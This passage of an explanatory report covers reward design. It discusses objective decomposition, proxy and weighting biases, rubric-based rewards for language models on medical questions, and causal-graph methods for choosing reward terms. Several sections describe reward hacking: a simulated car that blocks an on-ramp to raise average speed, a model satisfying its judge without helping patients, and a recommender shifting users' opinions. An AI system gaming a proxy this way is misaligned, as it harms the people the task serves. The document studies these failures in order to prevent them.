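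Dropping the unmeasured part creates the kind of omission that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes. Splitting can make this mistake more tempting, because measuring three parts out of four well looks nearly complete. Replacing the missing part with something that usually accompanies it does not fully solve the problem either. Neth points out that the theorem requires the proxy, but not the true utility, to rise with every feature the proxy includes. The theorem therefore also covers a person who cares only about x and uses y as a proxy because the two tend to go together. If the system can increase y by giving up x, it drives x to its minimum.

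A proxy can also measure effort instead of results. Woodward-Clyde wanted its staff to gain relevant experience, and in 1972 it compared the years of experience they had with the years they needed. The firm later decided to focus on the increase in experience, and switched to measuring the percentage of fees it spent on the programme for gaining experience. This figure is easy to find in the accounts, but spending is only a means of gaining experience. A manager under pressure to raise the figure could do so by paying for expensive courses that taught staff nothing.

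The alternative is a constructed scale, like the one for skilled labour at the factory sites, where somebody judges which description fits. For fear, the lowest level might be a passenger who reads or sleeps, followed by one who looks up whenever the car turns, one who grips the door handle, one who asks the car to slow down, and one who demands to get out. Such a scale covers fear from every cause, including those the designer hasn't thought of. It can also be reasonably unambiguous, because each level describes something an observer can see.

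A constructed scale still needs a judgment about how good each level is, because a higher level is not always better. Woodward-Clyde measured formal training by giving each professional 1 point for a bachelor's degree, 2 for a master's or 3 for a doctorate, and taking the average. Maximizing that average would mean employing only professionals with doctorates, but in 1972 the planners put the ideal at 2.25. Keeney and Nair then worked out which mixtures of staff would produce each average. They found that if a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates to reach 2.25. Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1 and judged 1.5 and 2.5 about equally bad.

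The main drawback of using a constructed scale in training is that it needs a judge, and a simulated car has no passenger to watch. One solution is to rate passengers' fear on some real rides, record the instrument readings from those rides, and fit a formula that predicts the ratings from the readings. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a similar arrangement for human decisions, in which one model predicts performance on each objective from the available attributes and another expresses preferences over the objectives. The simulator can then calculate predicted fear for every trip. But if none of the rated rides included a car drifting smoothly into the oncoming lane, the formula may predict little fear for that manoeuvre.

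## Evidence on decomposition: lists of objectives and scoring rubrics

Splitting an objective requires a complete list of parts, a measure for each, and the right way to combine them. Decision analysts have tested how well people list and weight their objectives. More recently, AI researchers have split "a good answer" into separately graded items and trained language models on the scores.

### What people leave off their lists

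Bond and colleagues measured omissions by asking people for their objectives and then showing them a longer list. In the first of their three studies, 62 business students wrote down everything that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as personal growth and geographic location. They ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked which of those they had already written down in some form.

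The students wrote down 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6 on the master list, of which 6.0 matched something they had written and 7.6 did not. On average, four of the ten objectives they ranked as most important were ones they had missed. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10 percent had missed the most important one.

These students ranked their objectives immediately after seeing which ones they had missed. This might have influenced the rankings, so in the second study, 70 executive MBA students did the ranking about a week later. Their omissions looked worse, with 35 percent having missed their most important objective and 79 percent at least one of their top five.

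People might also tick an item just because it looks sensible, and the third study tested for this. In it, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives. They later rated, from 1 to 9, each objective they had ticked and a bogus one about mentoring other employees, which nobody had mentioned. They gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had thought of, 6.8 to the ones they had missed and 2.9 to the bogus one, so they were not simply approving whatever they read. Even after a week, they had missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they considered relevant.

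Keeney found much the same at Seagate Software in the 1990s, when he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders and society. Together they named 39 objectives, and they agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent, and only one had named more than half.

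These figures may overstate the problem for a reward designer, because Bond and colleagues counted means objectives and fundamental objectives alike. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student who named only the second missed little. Asking Keeney's question, why each item matters, would merge many such pairs. On the other hand, the students matched items generously. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as covering "helps me make good networking contacts", which hid an omission.

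Bond and colleagues showed that people's lists of objectives are normally short, but did not test whether people with longer lists make better decisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives the reason to expect harm from a short list in AI training.

### Prompts that lengthen the list

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students who had listed their objectives for buying a poster why they had missed some. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

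The researchers then sorted each master list from the earlier studies into four categories. In the first MBA study, students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If their omissions had been spread evenly, those averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by the same number they were comparing. But it fits what the poster buyers reported. For example, a passenger who starts with physical discomfort may list jolts, noise and nausea but never think of fear.

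In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add more.

| Request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Think more deeply, with a warning that people usually list less than half | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| The warning, and add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
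| The warning, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| The warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| The warning, and consider four named categories | 3.56 | 81.4% |

Asking the students to check their lists produced almost no new objectives, but telling them that the lists were probably less than half complete produced many more. Higher targets also produced more objectives. The students rated the added objectives at 7.23 out of 9 and the original ones at 7.28, so they weren't padding their lists to reach the target. Naming categories gave no reliable advantage over the warning alone.

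Examples did not help and may have done harm. In another experiment, 158 students listed their objectives for choosing an MBA programme. Some had no help, some had five category headings, and some saw four sample objectives, three of which concerned reputation or ranking. When shown a master list, students who had seen the samples recognized an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 in each of the other two groups, although the category headings did lead to longer lists. A designer who asks what someone means by comfort and suggests "fewer jolts" as an example may therefore get answers mostly about that example.

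No prompt produced a complete list. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic marked an average of 21.9 objectives as relevant. Their unaided lists had included 9.6 of these, and a second attempt prompted by categories added 2.9, leaving about nine missing. Bond and colleagues recommend that people first make a list alone and then try to double its length. A group should combine its members' lists only after everyone has done both steps, because discussion can draw people away from their own ideas.

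A taxi company could follow this advice by combining lists from a few dozen passengers. But the combined list would include only what at least one passenger thought of, and passengers have little reason to mention a manoeuvre that no human driver has ever tried.

### How proxies and splitting distort the weights

A designer with a good list of objectives still has to find out how much each one matters, and people's answers depend on how the question describes it. Fischer and colleagues showed this by asking the same people to trade off the cost of pollution control against both the amount of illness pollution causes and the level of emissions, which is a proxy for illness.

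The two sets of judgments ought to agree. Suppose someone would pay $1 million to prevent ten illnesses, and cutting emissions by 100 tonnes prevents ten illnesses. She should then also pay $1 million for the cut, assuming she cares about emissions only because they make people ill. Almost everyone in the experiment gave emissions more weight than this reasoning justifies. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, point out that people given a proxy must work out its relation to the real objective themselves. They may lack the expertise and rely on a simple rule instead.

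Shi and Knox's comparisons of invented trips carry the same risk if they describe a ride by its peak jerk. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, suggest asking people to weight the fundamental objective and using a separate model to connect it to the proxy. For the car, the weight on jerk would be

(value of one unit less discomfort) × (discomfort that one unit of jerk causes)

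Passengers can supply the first number, but the second should come from data on real rides.

Splitting an objective can also change its weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives. The researchers split the objectives into three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker with those that inferred the weights from judgments of whole alternatives.

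*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains the effect by anchoring, proposing that people start with equal weights and then adjust them too little. Suppose a passenger thinks discomfort deserves a third of the total weight, alongside time and cost. If the designer lists all three objectives whole, equal weights give discomfort the right share. If the designer splits discomfort into jolts, noise, nausea and fear, it makes up four of the six items, so equal weights give it two thirds of the total. A passenger who adjusts only halfway back to her real view still gives it half. The car would then give up too much time and money for comfort, although her preferences have not changed.

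Marttunen and colleagues reviewed the five experiments on splitting, all of which reported a difference between split and unsplit weights. The effect appeared even when researchers had told people to avoid it. But Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups, which tend towards equality whatever the individuals do. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting could lower an attribute's weight as well as raise it. Its explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how strongly they feel about each. The designer therefore cannot correct the distortion by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of every split objective.

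Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend an alternative, which is to weight the main objectives first and then divide each weight among the parts. But when Marttunen and colleagues analysed 61 real decisions about energy and the environment, they found that weights obtained this way seemed sensitive to how many parts each objective had. People tend to avoid giving a main objective a very high or very low weight, so each part of an objective with few parts receives a large share of the total weight. Some analysts try to limit this effect by hiding the parts until people have weighted the main objectives.

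Shi and Knox's method has an advantage here because it infers weights from choices between whole trips, and Weber and colleagues found that the effect was smaller with methods based on whole alternatives. A designer can also test for it by fitting the weights twice, once with discomfort as a single item and once with it split, and comparing the total weight on discomfort.

### Turning "a good medical answer" into a score

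Developers of language models face the same problem whenever a task has no answer key. They can train a model on mathematics by checking its final answer and on programming by running its code. Most medical questions have no such check, because a good answer has to be accurate, complete, clear and safe. Developers often have a second language model, the judge, rate each answer from 1 to 10 instead, and they use that single number as a proxy for the whole vague objective.

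A rubric splits the objective into items that the judge can grade separately. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each item as having a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark showing whether a particular answer meets the criterion.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well as for testing. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, with a reference answer as a guide. Each item carried one of four labels: essential, important, optional or pitfall, the last being a mistake to avoid. In one version of the method, the judge decides whether the answer meets each item and a formula combines the decisions:

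r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with 15 items counts no more than a question with 7.

One training question describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. Two invented answers show how the scoring formula treats this question. One correctly calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, without warning of the danger. The other recommends 150 mEq and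 explains the danger but shows no calculation.

| Item | Weight | Full dose, no warning | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | not met |
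| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The answer that recommends five times the reference dose earns slightly more. This assumes a lenient judge, because the item on calculation steps also mentions the adjusted dose. A judge who refused credit for that reason would lower the first reward to 0.38, but an answer that could harm the patient would still earn more than a third of the marks. The items are sensible, but adding them up assumes that correct arithmetic is worth the same whether or not the final dose is safe. Preferential independence fails here, as it did for jolts and nausea in the car example.

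Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the formula. The judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, so no fixed weight limits how much the overdose lowers the score. This version performed better overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle, but nobody can see how the judge combines the items.

### What training on rubrics gained

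Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available language model. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, a judge model (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model trained on medical rubrics scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench than one trained on the judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10. This gain is relative, equal to far fewer than 31 points on HealthBench's percentage scale.

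A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues makes it easier to see where the gain came from. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. For all the rubric versions in the table below, the judge read the rubric and then gave one score.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
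| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Splitting the judgment into items added 8.1 points without a reference answer (23.9 to 32.0) but only 4.2 points with one (31.7 to 35.9). The benefits of splitting and of a reference answer therefore overlap, presumably because both give the judge information about what a good answer to that question should contain. Gunjal and colleagues write that their weakest rubric version significantly surpasses the plain rating with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

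The rubrics might also have worked because a stronger model wrote them and passed on its medical knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons better than the judge, wrote the rubrics in the table. But in a similar experiment, the judge, GPT-4o mini, wrote the rubrics itself without reference answers, and the trained model scored 32.7 percent. A model trained on the same judge's plain ratings had scored 23.9 percent, so most of that gain seems to come from splitting the judgment.

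Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on a single generic rubric for all questions, with items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information", and it did worse than the models trained on question-specific rubrics. This result bears on whether each part of the objective can be measured. Judging whether an answer "contains correct information" is nearly as hard as judging the whole answer, whereas checking that it recommends about 150 mEq takes no medical training.

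Other variations tested how much the list and the weights matter. Training only on the essential items scored 34.9 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the full rubric, so the less important items seem to have helped. Removing the labels that marked each item's importance raised the score to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2 percent. None of these differences is large, and a difference of one or two points may be chance, because the full rubric scored 35.9 percent in the table above and 37.2 percent here in what appears to be the same set-up. The results give some support for making the list complete, but little evidence that the importance labels helped. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes matter most.

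### Whether a higher rubric score means better answers

A rubric is useful only if the judge applies it correctly. For roughly 3,000 HealthBench questions, Gunjal and colleagues paired an answer that practitioners had approved with an altered, worse version, and had judge models of different sizes score both. Judges with a rubric gave the approved answer the higher score more often than judges without one, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics also helped when judges of different sizes supplied the reward for training. The resulting models scored 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

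This is good evidence that splitting the objective makes an answer easier to grade, but weaker evidence that the trained model gives better medical advice, because the researchers introduced the faults in the altered answers deliberately. A model in training may develop different faults, including ways of satisfying the judge without helping the patient.

The HealthBench gains have a similar limitation. In the experiment with 20,000 medical questions, language models wrote the training rubrics and physicians wrote the test rubrics, so the model was not simply tested on the rubric items it had trained on. But GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing. If it tends to give credit for confident wording, for example, training would make the model's answers sound more confident, and that would count as progress on the test.

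The science experiment included a test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions scored with an answer key rather than a rubric. Training on science rubrics raised the score by up to 7 percent relative to training on plain ratings. This gain was measured independently of the judge, but it is much smaller than the one on HealthBench. It also shows only that the model chose more correct options, and a good scientific explanation requires more than a correct answer.

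Developers can use both kinds of reward where some questions have answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes a study in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer, which a check against an answer key would miss.

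*Rubrics as Rewards* did not test whether physicians preferred the trained model's answers or whether patients would have been better off with them. A physician writing a rubric is also listing objectives, and the students and executives studied by Bond and colleagues left out about half or more of theirs. If the training and test rubrics both omit something, such as whether a frightened patient could follow the advice, the model's score can rise while its answers get worse in that respect. Asking physicians to rank whole answers without a rubric could reveal the omission.

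## Choosing upstream variables: the causal graph and the selection algorithm

A judge can grade a medical answer as soon as a model writes it, but many other objectives have a good measure that is unavailable during training. For these, Shi and Knox recommend substituting causally upstream variables. Their algorithm for selecting reward terms mainly removes redundant ones, but it uses an exact rule for when upstream variables can replace a later one.

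### Why a measure may be missing during training

Netflix wants its recommendations to satisfy members over the long term, but long-term metrics are noisy and delayed, according to *GenRec* (2026), which describes one of the company's ranking systems. Netflix therefore uses proxies, learned from past data, that estimate how strongly a short-term event correlates with long-term outcomes. It gives events with high estimates more weight in training.

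A delayed outcome can sometimes still be used directly. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that makes 12 decisions a week about suggesting exercise, with one outcome for the whole week. The system keeps that outcome as its objective and uses the variables in between to estimate how much each decision contributed to it. One method divides the weekly reward among the 12 decisions according to what happened after each. Another adds γΦ₂ − Φ₁ to the reward for week 1, where Φ is an estimate of the person's perceived utility and γ is the discount on later rewards. After discounting, week 2 adds γ(γΦ₃ − Φ₂), so the two Φ₂ terms cancel. Over many weeks, almost all that remains is the starting value, which no policy can change. The system gets earlier feedback, and the ranking of policies stays essentially the same.

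Other outcomes are too rare to measure quickly. Li, Shahane and colleagues (*From Lagging to Leading*, 2026) note that it may take years of crash records to judge the safety of a local road. They also cite an estimate that it would take decades of data to confirm from crashes alone that automated driving is safe. They studied hard braking instead, which was recorded on 18 times as many road segments as crashes were.

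Measurement can also cost too much. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives the example of a city that can't afford to monitor speeds on every road, so it monitors only the highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Finally, some measures are available only in deployment, such as passenger satisfaction for a self-driving car trained in a simulator.

### What the arrows mean

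A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. A directed path follows the arrows from one variable to another, and the graph is acyclic if no directed path returns to its starting variable. A source is a variable with no parents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates causal graphs with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and whether there is meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks. If someone sets the flame directly, by pouring on kerosene and lighting it with a match, the meat cooks differently but the gas knob doesn't move. An arrow in the graph therefore describes what would happen if someone changed a variable, which a correlation alone can't establish.

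Hard braking shows why this matters for a reward. Li and colleagues found that roads with more hard braking had more police-reported crashes in both California and Virginia, even after adjusting for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The estimated coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. One stretch of Californian freeway had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. On that stretch, traffic joining from one freeway crosses traffic leaving for another within about 100 metres.

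The layout of that junction probably causes both the braking and the crashes. Li and colleagues interpret hard braking as an evasive manoeuvre, so a car that learned not to brake hard there might crash more often. A road authority can use the correlation alone to find dangerous junctions, but a reward designer needs evidence that reducing hard braking would reduce crashes. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that a substitute for crashes should both correlate with their frequency and share their causal mechanism, but their study tests only the correlation.

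### The coverage rule

Shi and Knox draw a causal graph of all the candidate outcome variables and give each one a cost, which can reflect how hard it is to measure or how good the measurement is. The designer then marks the variables that the reward must account for. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its parents. A variable with no parents is covered only if it is selected.

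The idea is that a reward that accounts for all the causes of a variable already accounts for the variable itself. This fails if even one parent is uncovered. The rule also applies only from causes to effects, so selecting collisions doesn't by itself cover speed.

Here is an invented example in which the designer must cover collisions and discomfort.

| Variable | Cost | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance (F) | 2 | none |
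| Speed (S) | 2 | none |
| Harsh braking (B) | 3 | F and S |
| Collisions (C) | 10 | B |
| Discomfort (D) | 4 | B |

Selecting B covers both C and D, because B is their only parent. Selecting F and S also works, since together they cover B, which covers C and D. Selecting F alone fails because it leaves S, and therefore B, uncovered.

Shi and Knox prove that a selection covers every required variable exactly when it includes at least one variable on every directed path from a source to a required variable.

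To see why, suppose some path from a source to a required variable contains no selected variable. The required variable isn't selected, so it is covered only if all its parents are covered, including the previous variable on the path. The same is true of that variable, and so on back to the source. The source has no parents and isn't selected, so it isn't covered, and neither is the required variable.

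Suppose instead that the selection includes a variable on every path. If a required variable isn't selected, every path to any of its parents contains a selected variable, because that path continues to the required variable. We can repeat this argument for each unselected parent, moving back through the graph until we reach selected variables, which cover everything that follows.

### Finding the cheapest selection

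Finding the lowest-cost valid selection is like finding the lowest-cost way to stop water flowing through a network of pipes. Each variable is a pipe whose capacity equals the variable's cost, and each arrow is a connection of unlimited capacity. A reservoir feeds all the sources, and all the required variables drain into one tank. Selecting a variable closes its pipe. A selection is valid when it stops all water from reaching the tank, which requires a closed pipe on every path from a source to a required variable.

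The cheapest set of pipes that stops the water is called a minimum cut. Its cost can't be less than the greatest possible flow, because all the water must pass through the pipes in the cut. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the two are equal. In the example, the pipes for F and S can carry 2 units each, but the pipe for B can carry only 3, so at most 3 units can reach the tank. The cheapest selection is therefore B alone, at a cost of 3.

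The algorithm first finds the maximum flow. It then searches outward from the reservoir for places that more water could reach, including by rerouting the existing flow. It selects each variable whose pipe the search can reach the start of but not the end. With five variables, a designer could check all 32 selections, but with 30 variables there are more than a billion. The time needed to find a maximum flow grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

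Suppose speed also causes collisions directly, because a fast car sometimes hits something before it brakes. This adds an arrow from S to C, so selecting B no longer blocks every path.

| Selection | Cost | Valid in the original graph? | Valid with the arrow from S to C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | yes | no |
| F and S | 4 | yes | yes |
| B and S | 5 | yes | yes |
| B and C | 13 | yes | yes |
| C and D | 14 | yes | yes |

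The lowest-cost selection is now F and S, with a cost of 4. A designer who overlooked the extra arrow would choose B, and the reward would not penalize speeding as long as the car never braked hard. The algorithm always finds the lowest-cost selection for the graph it receives, but it can't detect a missing arrow.

Shi and Knox's costs don't distinguish variables that are expensive to observe during training from those that are impossible to observe. A designer can separate them by giving each unobservable variable a cost greater than the total cost of all the observable ones. If the algorithm then selects an unobservable variable, no valid selection uses only observable variables.

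Keeping only B may also make weighting harder. People already have trouble weighting proxies, and B's single weight would have to reflect both collisions and discomfort. Dropping C and D also removes measures that might have exposed gaming.

Causal statisticians had already used minimum cuts to choose what to measure. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) uses them to find the lowest-cost set of variables that separates two others in a causal graph. Smucler and Rotnitzky (2022), in *A note on efficient minimum cost adjustment sets in causal graphical models*, apply the method to studies of medical treatments, where a blood test costs more than a physical examination, which costs more than a survey. They want to block misleading connections between treatment and outcome, such as a shared cause, so they exclude the variables through which the treatment works, whereas Shi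 and Knox select variables on those causal routes. Smucler and Rotnitzky also choose, among sets with the same cost, the one that gives the most precise estimate. Shi and Knox have no such criterion, so they treat two selections with the same cost as equally good even if one predicts collisions much better.

When the designer doesn't know all the costs or arrows, Shi and Knox suggest a rougher procedure that starts with the required variables and replaces expensive ones with cheaper ancestors until the total fits a budget. They acknowledge that this can double count costs. In the example, B could replace both C and D, and a designer who priced each replacement separately would count B's cost twice. The designer also has to recheck coverage after each replacement, since F is a cheaper ancestor of C but doesn't cover it.

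### Breaking cycles

The algorithm needs an acyclic graph, but some variables affect each other. In Shi and Knox's example of trip time and collisions, hurrying can cause a collision, and a collision delays the car. They break such a cycle by deciding which variable is measurable first and deleting the arrow that leads back to it. Here they judge that trip time is measurable first, so they delete the arrow from collisions to trip time.

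The choice of which arrow to keep can determine what the reward omits. If trip time and collisions were the only variables, keeping the arrow from trip time to collisions would make trip time a source and the only parent of collisions, so selecting trip time would cover both. The reward would then omit collisions, except for the delay they cause. Keeping the opposite arrow would let collisions cover trip time. The order of the two variables is also debatable, because a collision is recorded immediately, while the length of a trip is known only at the end.

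A designer can avoid deleting real effects by using separate variables for different stages of the trip. Speed in the first ten minutes may affect whether the car crashes in the next ten, and a crash affects the delay after that. All the arrows run forward in time, so the graph has no cycles. The graph becomes larger, but a maximum-flow algorithm can handle the extra size.

### When the policy can bypass the selected variables

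Shi and Knox's graph contains only outcome variables. In the original example, F and S are sources because nothing else in the graph causes them, but the car's policy determines both. Suppose the designer adds the policy, P, as a source with arrows to F and S. The designer can't select P, because the reward has to measure a policy's results, not the policy itself. If F and S are the only variables that P affects directly, every path from P still passes through one of them, and selecting B still works.

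But besides setting the speed and following distance, a driving policy steers, responds to traffic lights and decides when to give way. A car could drive at a moderate speed, keep a long gap and never brake harshly, yet go through a red light and hit another vehicle. This adds an arrow from P to C. The only selectable variable on that path is C, so the selection must include C. Adding B covers discomfort as well and gives the lowest total, 13. Upstream substitution therefore can't replace measuring collisions, and if collisions aren't observable during training, no valid selection exists.

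One response is to add another variable between P and C. This is possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an arrow is direct only relative to the variables in the graph. If running red lights were the only other way for the policy to cause a crash, the designer could measure red-light running at a cost of, say, 2 and select it along with B for a total cost of 5. But this requires listing every way a car can crash, and the list is likely to have gaps, just as people's lists of objectives do.

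*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses AI systems with causal graphs that include the system's decision and the score it tries to maximize. A single decision here can represent the choice of a whole policy. The paper proves that a graph allows a system to have an incentive to control a variable, as a means of raising its score, only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the score. If the car's score is a reward that depends on B alone, no such path runs through C, so the car has no incentive to prevent collisions as such, and any effect it has on them is a side effect.

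Removing a path from the causal graph can also remove an unwanted incentive. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It might learn to change users' opinions, because emotional users may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions. The designer of the car, by contrast, wants a path through collisions, so that the car has a reason to influence them. These graphs show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and the designer has to know the causal relationships to draw them correctly.

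Front-door adjustment, a statistical method for estimating an action's effect through intermediate variables, has a similar requirement. *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (2022) explains that these variables must block every directed path from the action to the outcome. In one of its examples, three variables are sufficient, but removing one opens a path and makes the other two unusable.

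A trained system can use an unblocked path to raise the proxy without serving the true objective. In a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. A learning algorithm controlled some of the cars, and one of these, which had to join a highway from an on-ramp, learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The cars on the highway no longer had to let anyone in, so they kept moving fast and raised the average speed, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrived. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* had earlier tested the same substitution of speed for commute time and found that the true reward dropped sharply.

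Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the tenth car joins and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it waits on the ramp and the others travel at 30, the average is 27, so a reward for average speed favours keeping it there. Speed affects commute time, but the average doesn't show which cars are moving. Recording each car's speed throughout its trip would show that one is stationary. A variable can therefore fail to block a path because it is too coarse.

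Policies may bypass the proxy less often when people choose them. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects the experience of online platforms that use short experiments to predict long-term results. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely switch between good and bad over the longer term. The exceptions tended to involve content quality, pricing and aggressive efforts to make money. But one open problem the paper lists is lasting changes whose effects don't all pass through short-term proxies. Its evidence also comes from changes that companies chose to test, whereas a training algorithm searches for any policy that raises the reward.

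Upstream variables also bring back the problem of rewarding means objectives. For example, keeping a long gap is only a way to avoid collisions. Shi and Knox criticize rewards that build in people's ideas of how a task should be done, but their algorithm can select such terms when they cost less. If the terms block every path from the policy, the system can't bypass them, but the reward must also use them in the right formula.

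### What a linear reward loses

The coverage rule determines which variables are sufficient, but not how the reward should use them. A causal graph shows that C depends on S without showing whether the relationship is a straight line, a curve or a threshold. Shi and Knox's weighted sum can therefore fail once an upstream variable replaces a later one.

Suppose speed, v, ranges from 0 to 1. The benefit from faster progress is v, and the expected harm from collisions is v². The true value is therefore v − v², which is highest at v = 0.5:

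0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25

A reward with separate terms for progress and harm can match the true value, v − v², exactly, since progress minus harm is a weighted sum of the two. If the designer replaces harm with its cause, speed, the reward becomes wv for some weight w. A positive w gives the fastest speed the highest reward, and a negative w gives standing still the highest reward. Both speeds have a true value of 0, because 1 − 1² = 0 and 0 − 0² = 0. No nonzero weight leads to the best speed, and a weight of zero rewards every speed equally.

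Asking the passenger wouldn't reveal the mistake. With only one term, only the sign of its weight matters, and one comparison settles that. If she says that 0.5 is better than 0.2, the weight is positive. Under Shi and Knox's procedure, there would then be no reason to ask whether she also prefers 0.5 to 0.8, even though a yes would imply that the weight is negative.

Fitting a straight line to past trips doesn't help either. If the trips' speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best-fitting line is flat, as if speed made no difference. If the records come only from cautious drivers with speeds between 0 and 0.5, the line slopes upwards. Training the car on that line would push it to full speed, and the true value would fall from an average of about 0.17 in the records to 0.

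The designer can solve this by including v² as another variable, which Shi and Knox allow, but should add such terms after the selection. If v² is in the graph beforehand, its only parent is v, so selecting v covers v² and the algorithm drops v² as redundant, even though the formula needs it. The same can happen to jolts multiplied by duration when the selection covers both jolts and duration. These terms don't belong in the causal graph anyway, because a variable and its square are not distinct things that could cause one another.

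The designer still has to know which curve to use. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of a reward for reducing stop-and-go traffic that uses two upstream variables in nonlinear ways:

r = |v*| − |v* − v| − α × (sum over cars of max[h* − h, 0])

Here v* is the desired speed of the traffic, v is its actual speed, h is a car's gap to the vehicle in front and α is a weight. The reward falls as the speed moves away from v* in either direction. It also penalizes each gap shorter than h*, but larger gaps earn no extra reward. With v* set to 0.5, the speed terms would give the right answer in the example above, but only because the designer already knew the best speed.

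Part of the formula can come from data. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) does this for HeartSteps, a programme that encourages physical activity. It predicts the average reward from intermediate variables, including a short-term outcome and the user's engagement, and trains on the prediction instead of the reward. The prediction varies less by chance, which makes the effects of the system's actions easier to detect. But the prediction is still a weighted sum, so it would be wrong about speed in the same way unless its variables included a suitable nonlinear function of speed.

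## When an upstream variable can stand in for a later outcome

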